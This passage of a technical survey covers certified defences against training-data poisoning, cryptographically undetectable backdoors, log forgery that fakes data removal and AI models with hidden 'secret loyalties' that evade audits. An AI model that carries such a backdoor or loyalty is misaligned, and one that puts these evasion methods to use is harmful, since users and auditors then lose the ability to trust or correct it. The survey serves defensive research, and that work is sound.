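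Two simplifications make the ranges wider than necessary. AGT picks the worst k records separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to use the same k records for all of them. It also treats every batch as if it could contain all k.

The researchers measured how much precision these shortcuts lose on a tiny problem with 128 training points, a classifier with 10 weights and one flipped label. They compared AGT's ranges with exact ones from mixed-integer programming, which tracks the attacker's choices throughout training. The exact ranges had a total width of 15.3 and took 54 minutes to compute. AGT's simple ranges took about two seconds, but their total width was 339.7.

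On larger problems, only the simple ranges were practical. For a network that predicts household electricity use with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, AGT gave a meaningful limit on the error even when the attacker could slightly alter 10,000 records. The guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks.

Another test fine-tuned only the final layer of a small network that detects abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images. Half of each batch came from a new type of scan that the attacker might have poisoned. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model would classify correctly under any allowed poisoning. It fell below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning if the attacker could change every pixel by more than 0.02 in about 500 images per batch. If the attacker could only change labels, this took about 600 images per batch.

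Triggers were harder to certify against. Certified accuracy fell below 50% when each pixel of the test image could vary by 0.009, even with no poisoned training data.

### From weights to predictions

Sosnin and colleagues criticise unlearning certificates that only limit the distance between two sets of weights. This limit doesn't directly show how far the predictions can differ, and it can make a harmless difference look serious. If poisoning could move the mail filter's unused third weight anywhere between −100 and 100, the limit on total distance would have to be at least 100, even though no message's score would change.

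AGT also starts with limits on the weights, but then checks the predictions. The criticism applies less to certified removal, which uses noise to turn a limit on distance into a limit on behaviour.

### One poisoned record, one vote

Like SISA, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the data among separately trained models and takes a majority vote. A poisoned record can affect only one model, so the proof assumes that the attacker controls that model's vote completely and doesn't need to track the weights.

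For this to work, adding a record must not move other records to different models. DPA assigns each record to a model using a number calculated from the record itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. It also sorts each model's records and fixes the random seed, so that a model whose data haven't changed comes out exactly the same.

If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction can withstand

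(n₁ − n₂) / 2

changed records, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. The division by two is there because switching one model's vote takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. Adding or deleting a record counts as one change, but altering a record counts as two, since the old version may have gone to one model and the new version to another.

Withstanding 250 added records therefore takes about 500 models, even if all of them vote for the same class. If 80% vote for one class and 20% for another, it takes about 834.

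Each extra model leaves less data for the others. The table shows results for MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy has fallen to 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
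| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

DPA works very well on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 left each with only 200 images, and the guarantee weakened because the models disagreed more. A guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered images, while the white-patch backdoor in Goel and colleagues' experiments needed about 100.

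A variant of DPA does much better if the attacker can only change labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are split among the models. On CIFAR-10, this variant withstood 392 wrong labels with 89% accuracy. It offers no guarantee against an attacker who also adds a patch to the images.

In a comparison on MNIST with wrong labels, DPA gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every case. But DPA needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, while AGT took a few seconds.

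*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the voting scheme by using each record in several models, which gives every model more data, and reports stronger guarantees. Further improvement may be limited, though. If a task takes m records to learn, N records are enough for N/m competent models, and a vote among them can withstand at most about N/(2m) changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no method can beat DPA by more than a constant factor, provided DPA's models learn from as little data as possible.

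*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, because they can count the votes for each input as it arrives. But the results in the table are for ordinary test images. A patch could make even the clean models disagree, and a narrow lead would mean a weak guarantee for the patched image.

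### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every step. If an attack would succeed with probability p on a model trained without the poisoned record, it succeeds with probability at most e^ε·p + δ on a model trained with it, where ε and δ have the same meaning as in certified removal.

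With k poisoned records, the owner has to apply this limit k times, which gives

e^(kε)·p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Suppose ε = 1, δ is negligible and the attack would work 1% of the time on a clean model. One poisoned record could raise that to at most 2.7%, three records to 20% and four to 55%. With five, the limit is 148%, which rules nothing out because no success rate can exceed 100%. With 250 records, the limit is the clean model's rate multiplied by e²⁵⁰, a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁰⁸.

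Applying the limit k times overstates how much k records can change the result, but a better calculation still wouldn't give a useful guarantee here. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise formula for certified removal requires a standard deviation of about 4.8 times one record's largest possible effect. If 250 records all push in the same direction, they can move the result by about 52 standard deviations, which is too much for the noise to hide. An owner could make ε much smaller, but the extra noise would reduce accuracy, which was already very low for private training in Koloskova and colleagues' tests.

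Better calculations strengthen the guarantee against small attacks. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the smallest valid δ for every value of ε instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, and handles added and deleted records separately. It also adds noise both during training and to the test input, so one guarantee covers both the poisoned records and a small trigger. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

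In practice, private training may resist poisoning better than its guarantee implies. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) presents attacks on privately trained models that succeeded once there were enough poisoned records, as the theory predicts, but did less damage than the theory allows. That could mean private training is a stronger defence than anyone has proved, or that better attacks exist.

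### Adding noise to the training images

In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) make many copies of the training set, add different random noise to each, train a model on each copy and combine the models' predictions. The models can hardly learn a trigger pattern that is faint compared with the noise.

Write δᵢ for the pattern that the attacker adds to image i. The guarantee holds as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²) < R

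where R depends on the amount of noise and on how clearly the models favour one answer. The limit applies to all the patterns together, so if the attacker uses the same pattern in 250 images, its size has to be below R/15.8.

Levine and Feizi note that the largest R reported for a two-digit version of MNIST is 2 pixels. Spread over 250 images, that allows a change of about an eighth of a pixel in each, which is not enough for even a small white patch. They also point out that the guarantee doesn't cover changed labels. RAB compares the model with one trained on images without the patterns, but that second model's training data may still have the attacker's labels.

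*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines this kind of noise with training on random samples of the data. Its guarantees set separate limits on the number of poisoned records, the changes to images and labels, and the size of the trigger at test time. They can therefore cover a stronger pattern in a few images than RAB's single limit allows. The attacker in this framework can alter records but can't add or delete any, so the guarantees don't directly cover someone who posts new documents on the web.

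### Attempts on language models

Voting is harder for models that write text, because changing one token can change every token after it. Sensible answers can also differ in wording, which splits the vote.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token. Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), can also calculate how many records an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful output, which is often more than it takes to change the output at all. Suppose five of ten models vote for token A, four for B and one for C. An attacker can make B win by changing one vote, but would have to change three to make C win.

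Their largest test split 50,000 examples of an AI agent using software tools among 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion weights. Each copy was fine-tuned on only 100 examples. By vote, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, changing the vote to a different valid tool would require changing at least 249 examples, almost the maximum possible with 500 votes.

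This is the strongest result of its kind for a language model, and it covers about as many records as the 250 documents used in Souly and colleagues' attack. But that attack poisoned the pretraining data, whereas TPA protects only against poison in the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same base model, so a backdoor in that model could control every vote. The owner would have to train 500 models from scratch to cover pretraining as well. If the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model were divided among them, each would get about half a billion.

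Running the 500 copies one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees for longer text were much weaker. Developers use human preferences between answers to make models helpful and harmless. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of these preferences among 20 copies of three small models. Plain voting guaranteed that about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same if one record was changed, but less than one token on average if nine were changed. TPA's guarantees against one specific harmful answer covered more tokens. On average, it could rule out an attacker forcing any of that answer's first 20 to 25 tokens by changing one record, or any of its first eight or nine by changing nine.

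The same 20 copies resisted a real attack better than the proof guarantees. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, a single OLMo model mentioned Tesla as the attacker wanted in up to 49% of cases, while the 20 copies together did so in under 6%. Every copy had presumably trained on some poison, so the worst-case guarantee didn't apply. The paper lists triggered backdoors among the problems its guarantees don't solve.

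### Guarantees for a model that already exists

DPA, differential privacy and RAB all require the owner to train in a special way, so none of them can certify an ordinary model after an attack. An owner who is willing to retrain could still switch to DPA, and wouldn't need a list of the poisoned records. Since each record trains only one model, training all of them could take about as much compute as a single ordinary run. Answering requests would take far more compute than with an ordinary model, because every request has to go through hundreds of models.

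AGT comes closer to what the owner of an existing model needs. If the attacker only added records, the clean dataset is the owner's dataset with up to k records removed. AGT can calculate ranges for removals without clipping the gradients, because it has to consider only records that the owner already has. Removal also gave the tightest ranges of the types of change that Sosnin and colleagues compared. An owner who had logged the starting weights, the order of the records and the settings could therefore repeat an ordinary training run while calculating these ranges, and certify some of the model's answers. This would take more computation than retraining, and for a large language model the ranges would almost certainly be too wide to certify anything.

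*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents what it calls the first general method for ordinary, unmodified training that is both sound and complete. A sound method never certifies a prediction that the poison could have changed, and a complete one certifies every prediction that the poison could not have changed. Sosnin and colleagues' exact version requires a lot of computation because it includes a separate copy of every weight for each training step, so they used it on a classifier with 10 weights.

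If the poisoned records planted a backdoor, the existing model and a clean one give different answers when the trigger appears, so even a perfect calculation couldn't certify those answers, which are the ones that worry the owner most. A sound method can show which of the model's other answers the poison can't have affected, but removing the backdoor still requires changing the model.

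## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A model's owner would normally look for a backdoor before trying to remove it, but cryptographers have proved that no practical test can tell some backdoored models from clean ones. They have also shown that, for a few simple kinds of task, an owner can remove a backdoor without finding it.

### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

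Suppose the bank receives either this model or an honestly trained one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags the clean model)| ≤ a negligible amount

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. An amount is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

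The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only run the model on inputs of their choice, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for testers who can read all the weights. An owner has the weights, so only a white-box undetectable backdoor would defeat every efficient test available to them.

### Which models the theorems cover

The black-box theorem covers every kind of classifier. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding an input on which the two models differ is as hard as forging a signature. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

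Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check but still can't produce a trigger. Each signature also works for only one message, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing many attacked inputs doesn't help anyone make a new attacked input. Defences that reconstruct a single trigger and train the model to ignore it would therefore fail.

The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The main example is random Fourier features. The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an audit of the code and data would find nothing wrong. Distinguishing these numbers from untampered ones would require solving problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum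 computers. A similar theorem covers one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, under a different assumption.

This white-box backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. The same small change works on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use it too.

Researchers have since tried to extend the result to more realistic networks. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the original theorem in software, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) cites work by Kalavasis and colleagues on language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the guarantee to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. In one of its CIFAR-10 tests, the trigger made a backdoored ResNet-18 classify 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean model. Ordinary accuracy was 91%, compared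 with 94% for the clean model, though there was no gap in accuracy on a set of blood-cell images. A test might well detect a three-point gap, so the formal guarantee may not cover everything about the trained model.

In the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) describes a stranger result, apparently the one in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). An attacker with the key can take any input and find a very different one that produces the same output. The network can be deep, but its first layer has to be random and compress the input, among other conditions. Weights with and without the backdoor have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a tester tell them apart.

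Almost every honestly trained network of this kind therefore has the same weakness. The attacker's only advantage is knowing how to exploit it, which anyone else could do only by breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. No measurement of the weights could show that this threat is gone, because the weights are ordinary. To remove it, the owner would have to replace the first layer with fresh random numbers and retrain the rest.

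### A backdoor that gradient descent can't change

Fine-tuning may weaken an ordinary backdoor because the neurons that detect the trigger also respond slightly to other inputs. If the backdoor instead checks for a valid signature, the owner can't produce one, so that part of the network stays inactive on everything they could train on. In most natural designs, its gradients are then zero.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove something more general. Anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size, with one extra layer and exactly the same outputs, whose gradient is zero for every loss function. The new network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight a little doesn't affect the output. A step of gradient descent then gives

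w ← w − η∇L(w) = w − 0 = w

and a million steps leave the weights exactly where they were. The original network can be one with a backdoor.

This means that further training can't be guaranteed to remove a backdoor from all possible weights, even with more steps, better data or a higher learning rate. Such a guarantee needs an assumption about how the backdoor got into the model. In the experiments where fine-tuning removed a backdoor, ordinary training on poisoned data had put it there.

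An owner would easily spot a network converted in this way, because it would not learn from any example. The proof also treats the network's outputs as 0 or 1. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can also survive gradient descent.

The theorem also applies only to losses that depend on the network's outputs. Weight decay and added noise change the weights regardless of the outputs. Training further can therefore still be a sound rule if it includes enough noise, as in Koloskova and colleagues' method, but it then saves little compared with retraining.

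### Attackers who control more than the data

In all these results, the attacker chooses the weights, the network's design or the random numbers used in training, so none of them shows that poisoned records alone can create an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not create one, because existing defences can find the statistical traces that poisoned data leave in a model.

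These theorems therefore give an owner no reason to think a backdoor is impossible to find if it came from poisoned web pages picked up in the owner's own training run. They matter more to someone who downloaded a model, paid another company to train it, or suspects that an intruder had access to the training system.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin study this stronger kind of attacker experimentally, by editing a network's weights directly. Some neurons in an ordinary network respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns, but the rest of the network largely ignores these neurons. The attack gives them control over the output when the trigger is present, and its edits are meant to evade known defences. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these backdoors have evaded existing defences but have not been proved undetectable, although they think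 some may be undetectable in the formal sense.

A handcrafted backdoor involves no poisoned records, so methods that unlearn such records can't remove it. The owner can still remove it by retraining with trusted code and data or by returning to a checkpoint saved before the weights were edited.

### Getting the right answer from a model that may be wrong

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to hand washing, which removes germs that nobody can see. The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Vafa illustrates it with a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes. Someone who needs 595 + 1431 can't be sure the calculator will get that sum right, so they pick a random number r and compute (595 + r) + (1431 − r) instead. They repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

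The same trick works for any linear function f, meaning one for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose a model M gives the right value of f on 99% of inputs. The other 1% includes every input with the attacker's trigger. To find f(x) for an input that may contain the trigger, the owner does the following:

1. Draw r at random from all possible inputs.
2. Run the model on x + r and on r.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first.

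If both answers are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). As long as the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, x + r is as random as r. The model then has a 1% chance of getting each query wrong, even if x contains the trigger. The chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 1% + 1% = 2%. If x contains the trigger, running the model directly on x would give the attacker's answer every time.

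Repeating the procedure with a new r each time and taking the majority answer makes errors rare. With three pairs of queries, the chance of a wrong result is at most about 1 in 845. That limit falls to about 1 in 13,000 with five pairs and about 1 in 37 million with eleven. The method works as long as the model is wrong on fewer than a quarter of inputs, because each pair is then right more than half the time. The owner can estimate the model's error rate from a random sample of correctly labelled examples, and doesn't need to know the trigger or even whether there is one.

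This repair doesn't change the weights, yet the owner has a proof that the answers are almost always right.

### Why the queries have to be far from the input

Randomised smoothing also runs the model on altered inputs, but it keeps them close to the original. It adds random noise to many copies of x and takes the most common answer. If a share p of all noisy copies get that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to x smaller than

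σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At p = 99%, this distance is about 2.3σ.

That guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. An attacker who cares about one input x can make the model wrong everywhere around it while hardly affecting average accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues cite research suggesting that poisoning the data is enough to do this. Self-correction avoids the problem because its queries are spread across all possible inputs, so an attacker would have to make the model wrong on a large share of them.

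### What the proofs cover

Most real inputs don't wrap around. With ordinary real numbers, x + r can fall outside the range of valid inputs, and where it falls depends on x, which the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by picking two random points on a straight line through x, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. If the points u and v lie at distances a and b from x, in the same direction, the estimate is

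f(x) ≈ [a · M(v) − b · M(u)] / (a − b)

This follows the line back to x. The method repeats it many times and takes the median.

The estimate magnifies small errors in the model's answers. If the distances are 0.9 and 0.8, the estimate is 9·M(v) − 8·M(u), so an error of 0.01 in each answer can become an error of 0.17. The magnification increases as inputs contain more numbers, because nearly all random points in a high-dimensional space are close to its edge, so the two points are at similar distances from x. For inputs of n numbers, the theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the truth if the model is within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. With 1,000 numbers, the model has to be 20,000 times as precise as the guaranteed answer. But the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the owner needs no clean data except to check the model's accuracy.

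A similar method works for polynomials. If the highest power is d, the owner queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. Vafa explains that with exact arithmetic that wraps around, this works when the model is wrong on up to 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, or 11% for a quadratic. With real numbers, the bound on the error grows by a factor of about 4(80nd²)ᵈ. For a quadratic function of 1,000 numbers, the factor is roughly 400 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues show that rapid growth is unavoidable for a closely related guarantee, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

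Their strongest guarantee is for functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of "yes" answers among certain inputs is odd or even. The theorem covers functions in which every parity that matters has a weight of at least τ, such as shallow decision trees. If a model is sufficiently accurate, a backdoor can't remove one of these parities or add a false one, so the owner can extract the same list with or without a backdoor. The owner then estimates the weights from clean data and builds a new model.

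The untrusted model contributes only the list of parities, so the attacker has almost no influence on the new model. In the terms of certified removal, this is like ε = 0 with a tiny δ, except that the comparison is with a clean model the defender chooses. The method doesn't require a list of poisoned records, but the untrusted model must be extremely accurate. For decision trees with seven levels and 128 yes-or-no features, it can be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000.

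All these theorems assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed over their range and that the true answers nearly follow a function of the right kind. The attacker can choose the model but not the true answers.

The owner needs some such structure. If the right answer for each input is unrelated to the right answers for others, the owner learns nothing about the right answer for x by querying the model on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in this case no method that only queries the model can do substantially better than learning from scratch. They report that Christiano and colleagues have a similar result, under cryptographic assumptions, for defenders who can read the weights.

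### How far this is from a language model

A language model doesn't meet these conditions. A random string of tokens is gibberish, and a model that handles real prompts well may do anything with gibberish. There is also no general rule for combining the answers to random questions into the answer to a user's question. Arithmetic is an exception, since an owner could disguise the numbers in a sum as with the faulty calculator, but no comparable method exists for writing secure code or refusing a dangerous request.

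Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. They leave open whether more realistic kinds of data have a structure that self-correction could use, and whether self-correction would be more powerful with access to the weights.

Even where self-correction works, the backdoor is still in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the correction and use the trigger. Customers of an online service would have to trust the owner to apply the correction to every request, since they can't see how the service produces its answers.

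## How could an owner prove to others that the threat is gone?

An owner who has retrained or repaired a poisoned model may have to convince people who didn't see the work done, such as customers or a regulator. Showing them the final weights isn't enough, because some kinds of backdoor can't be found by any efficient test of the weights. Outsiders must also consider that the owner may have skipped the expensive repair and lied about it.

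### Forging a clean training history

An owner would naturally hand over a log of the training run, with the checkpoint, the batch of records and the settings for every step. An auditor can load a checkpoint, train on the stated batch and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding differs between machines, so the auditor has to accept a small gap, ε, between the two.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show how a dishonest owner could exploit that gap. The owner keeps the old model and all its checkpoints, and rewrites only the list of batches. Wherever a batch contained a record that the owner has promised to remove, the owner looks for a batch B′ without that record for which

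‖wₜ₊₁ − g(wₜ, B′)‖ ≤ ε

where g(wₜ, B′) stands for the weights after one training step on B′. Every step in the forged log passes the check, and the log describes a run that never used the record. The model hasn't changed at all.

Such batches exist because a training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and the averages of large batches are much alike. Suppose the updates from single records have variance σ². Two random batches of b records then produce updates within 2ε of each other with probability at least

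(1 − σ²/(bε²))²

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 81% for batches of 1,000 records and 99.8% for batches of 100,000.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. To hide the use of one image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the best match. With batches of 1,000, the gap was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

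They conclude that neither the weights nor a series of checkpoints can show that a record was absent, so an auditor has to check the process that produced them. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise calls definitions that compare a model with a retrained one "generally not auditable". Certified removal has the same problem, because its guarantee holds only if the owner ran the algorithm and drew the random noise it requires.

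### How practical is forging?

A gap of 10⁻⁶ may be enough to expose the forger. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the result varies when a training step is honestly recomputed. For the same kind of digit-reading network, repeating a step on the same type of GPU gave a difference of about 10⁻⁸.

They also forged batches for several small networks. When the forger had to replace every record in a batch, the gap was usually at least 10,000 times the largest honest gap. When the forger had to replace only one record, the gap ranged from roughly the honest level to nearly 100,000 times that level, depending on the record and the stage of training. A forger has to replace the record every time it appears, so a single bad match is enough to expose the forgery.

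It is hard for an auditor to choose the tolerance ε. With deterministic settings, Suliman and colleagues found no difference on the same hardware, but differences of up to 10⁻⁶ between two types of GPU. An auditor who set ε to 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest owner who had trained on the other type of GPU, but one who set it to 10⁻⁶ might accept a forgery. Low-precision arithmetic, which is common in language model training, makes the differences between honest runs even larger. In one low-precision test that replaced one record in a hundred, the differences produced by forgery were sometimes no larger than those between honest runs.

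Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, apply a stricter test, asking whether a different set of records could produce exactly the same step. They prove that forgery is impossible at a checkpoint if certain conditions hold, and an auditor can check those conditions efficiently. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some that the earlier method had judged forgeable. This doesn't really contradict the earlier result, which concerned approximate matches. But Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably, so accepting an approximate match is riskier than it seems.

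Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question through geometry. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the records whose gradients match a target to within ε occupy a volume of at most the order of

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving ε shrinks this bound by a factor of 2⁵⁰. Ordinary data would almost never contain such a record by chance, so a forger would have to use odd ones that a statistical test could pick out. That reasoning is convincing for records that a forger invents. It is less convincing for Thudi and colleagues' method, which searches for combinations of real records, each of them perfectly ordinary.

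Poison is probably harder to disguise than the records in these experiments. Suliman and colleagues found that forging works best on low-loss records, because their gradients are small and easy to imitate. A patched image with the wrong label has a high loss until the model learns the backdoor, so its early appearances in training should be hard to forge.

### Who chose the batches?

Even a perfect check of every step leaves a loophole. Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner could forge the list of batches first and then actually train on it. The computation would be genuine and every record would be clean, but the new weights could still end up close to the old ones.

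Shumailov and colleagues showed that a model can learn behaviour from the order of its training data, even when that behaviour isn't in the data itself. An auditor therefore needs to know that the owner didn't pick the batches to produce a particular result.

One remedy is to fix the random choices in advance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a way for the owner to commit to a random seed, which determines the order of the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two kinds of forgery: choosing batches that only look random, and replacing a removed record with its nearest neighbour in the same class.

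### Checking the training without repeating it

The log that Thudi and colleagues attack comes from a scheme called proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues designed to settle who trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would struggle to invent a plausible training history. An owner could fake a removal much more easily, because they already have the real history and need to change only a few steps.

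Checking everything by rerunning a complete training log would also take as much computation as the original training, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on enforcing rules for large training runs. Owners are unlikely to hand over their data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests having a trusted third party do the checking under a legal duty of secrecy.

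Spot checks reduce the cost. Suppose the owner has falsified k steps, the auditor recomputes a random share q of all steps, and recomputation always exposes a false one. The chance of missing all of them is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If the owner has hidden 250 poisoned documents, each from a different batch, an auditor who recomputes a random 2% of the training steps would miss them all only 0.6% of the time. But an owner who swapped in a different model at a single step would go undetected 98% of the time. The auditor should therefore also recompute the steps where the weights changed most.

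A model temporarily overfits to records it has just trained on, so an auditor can test whether the declared records caused this overfitting at the right time. Choi and colleagues, who use this test, report that their checks catch all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that evidence of training on the declared data doesn't rule out training on undeclared data as well. That is a serious weakness here because poisoners add extra data.

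Zero-knowledge proofs would let an owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but the obstacle is the time they take. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with 13 billion weights would need about 20 minutes per step.

Their own system builds a signed record while training runs:

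1. Record a hash of the batch, which is a short code that changes if the data change.
2. Record compact fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state before and after the step.
3. Sign the entry and link it to the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain.
4. Replay a random sample of steps to check that the declared training code gives the recorded result.

Multiplying the weights by a fixed matrix gives the fingerprint, a much shorter list of numbers. A false update that leaves this list unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in a replay.

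Liu and Sharma report that training a language model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the owner discloses the data, a verifier can ask whether the training included a given record.

The practical version runs a scrambled program on the owner's machines to sign the entries. Liu and Sharma assume that the owner can't copy, alter or imitate this program, but a determined insider might. The auditor also needs the starting weights, so the method can't certify an old model whose owner didn't keep them.

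If an owner retrains the model, a record of the new training run could serve as evidence that the run left out the poisoned documents already identified. It wouldn't show that the remaining data are harmless, and a search for a poisoned document wouldn't match a reworded copy.

### What a clean test result shows

Behavioural tests are cheaper, and outsiders can run them without seeing the training data. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

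p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An auditor who runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so random prompts will almost certainly never include the right one. The model could misbehave every time the trigger appears and still pass all 3,000 tests. The 0.1% limit would even be correct, because it describes ordinary prompts. (A trigger scanner can narrow the search.)

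An attacker can also choose triggers that a laboratory is unlikely to reproduce. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company.

Testing is much more useful when the owner knows the trigger. If 300 varied prompts containing the trigger never set off the attack, its success rate on such prompts is probably below 1%. This estimate doesn't hold if the prompts are 300 rewordings of one prompt, because those aren't independent tests, or if the owner kept adjusting the repair until those same 300 prompts passed.

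Athena, a method from Sommer and colleagues, uses backdoors to check whether a company has deleted data. People who contribute data plant a backdoor in their records, with a trigger that only they know. After asking the company to delete the records, they try the trigger. Suppose it works 90% of the time if the records are still in use and 10% of the time by chance if they aren't. A contributor could try it ten times and conclude that the company kept the data if at least six attempts succeed. This test would be wrong less than 0.2% of the time, whether the company kept the data or deleted it.

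This works because the contributors know their own triggers, while the victim of an attack usually doesn't know the attacker's. But a company that discovered a contributor's trigger could cheat by suppressing the model's response to it while keeping the data's other effects.

### When there may be no trigger

The hardest case for testing is a model with a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines this as a model that advances the interests of a specific actor without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. The model may act on the loyalty only when given a password, or it may look for opportunities to do so in every conversation.

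Without a fixed trigger, an auditor has no attack success rate to measure. The auditor would have to guess whom the model serves, construct situations in which that actor would gain, and compare how the model behaves in them with how it behaves when someone else would benefit. A harmful act might also be rare and hard to tell from an honest mistake. According to the paper, people can already train open models to have simple secret loyalties that black-box audits fail to detect.

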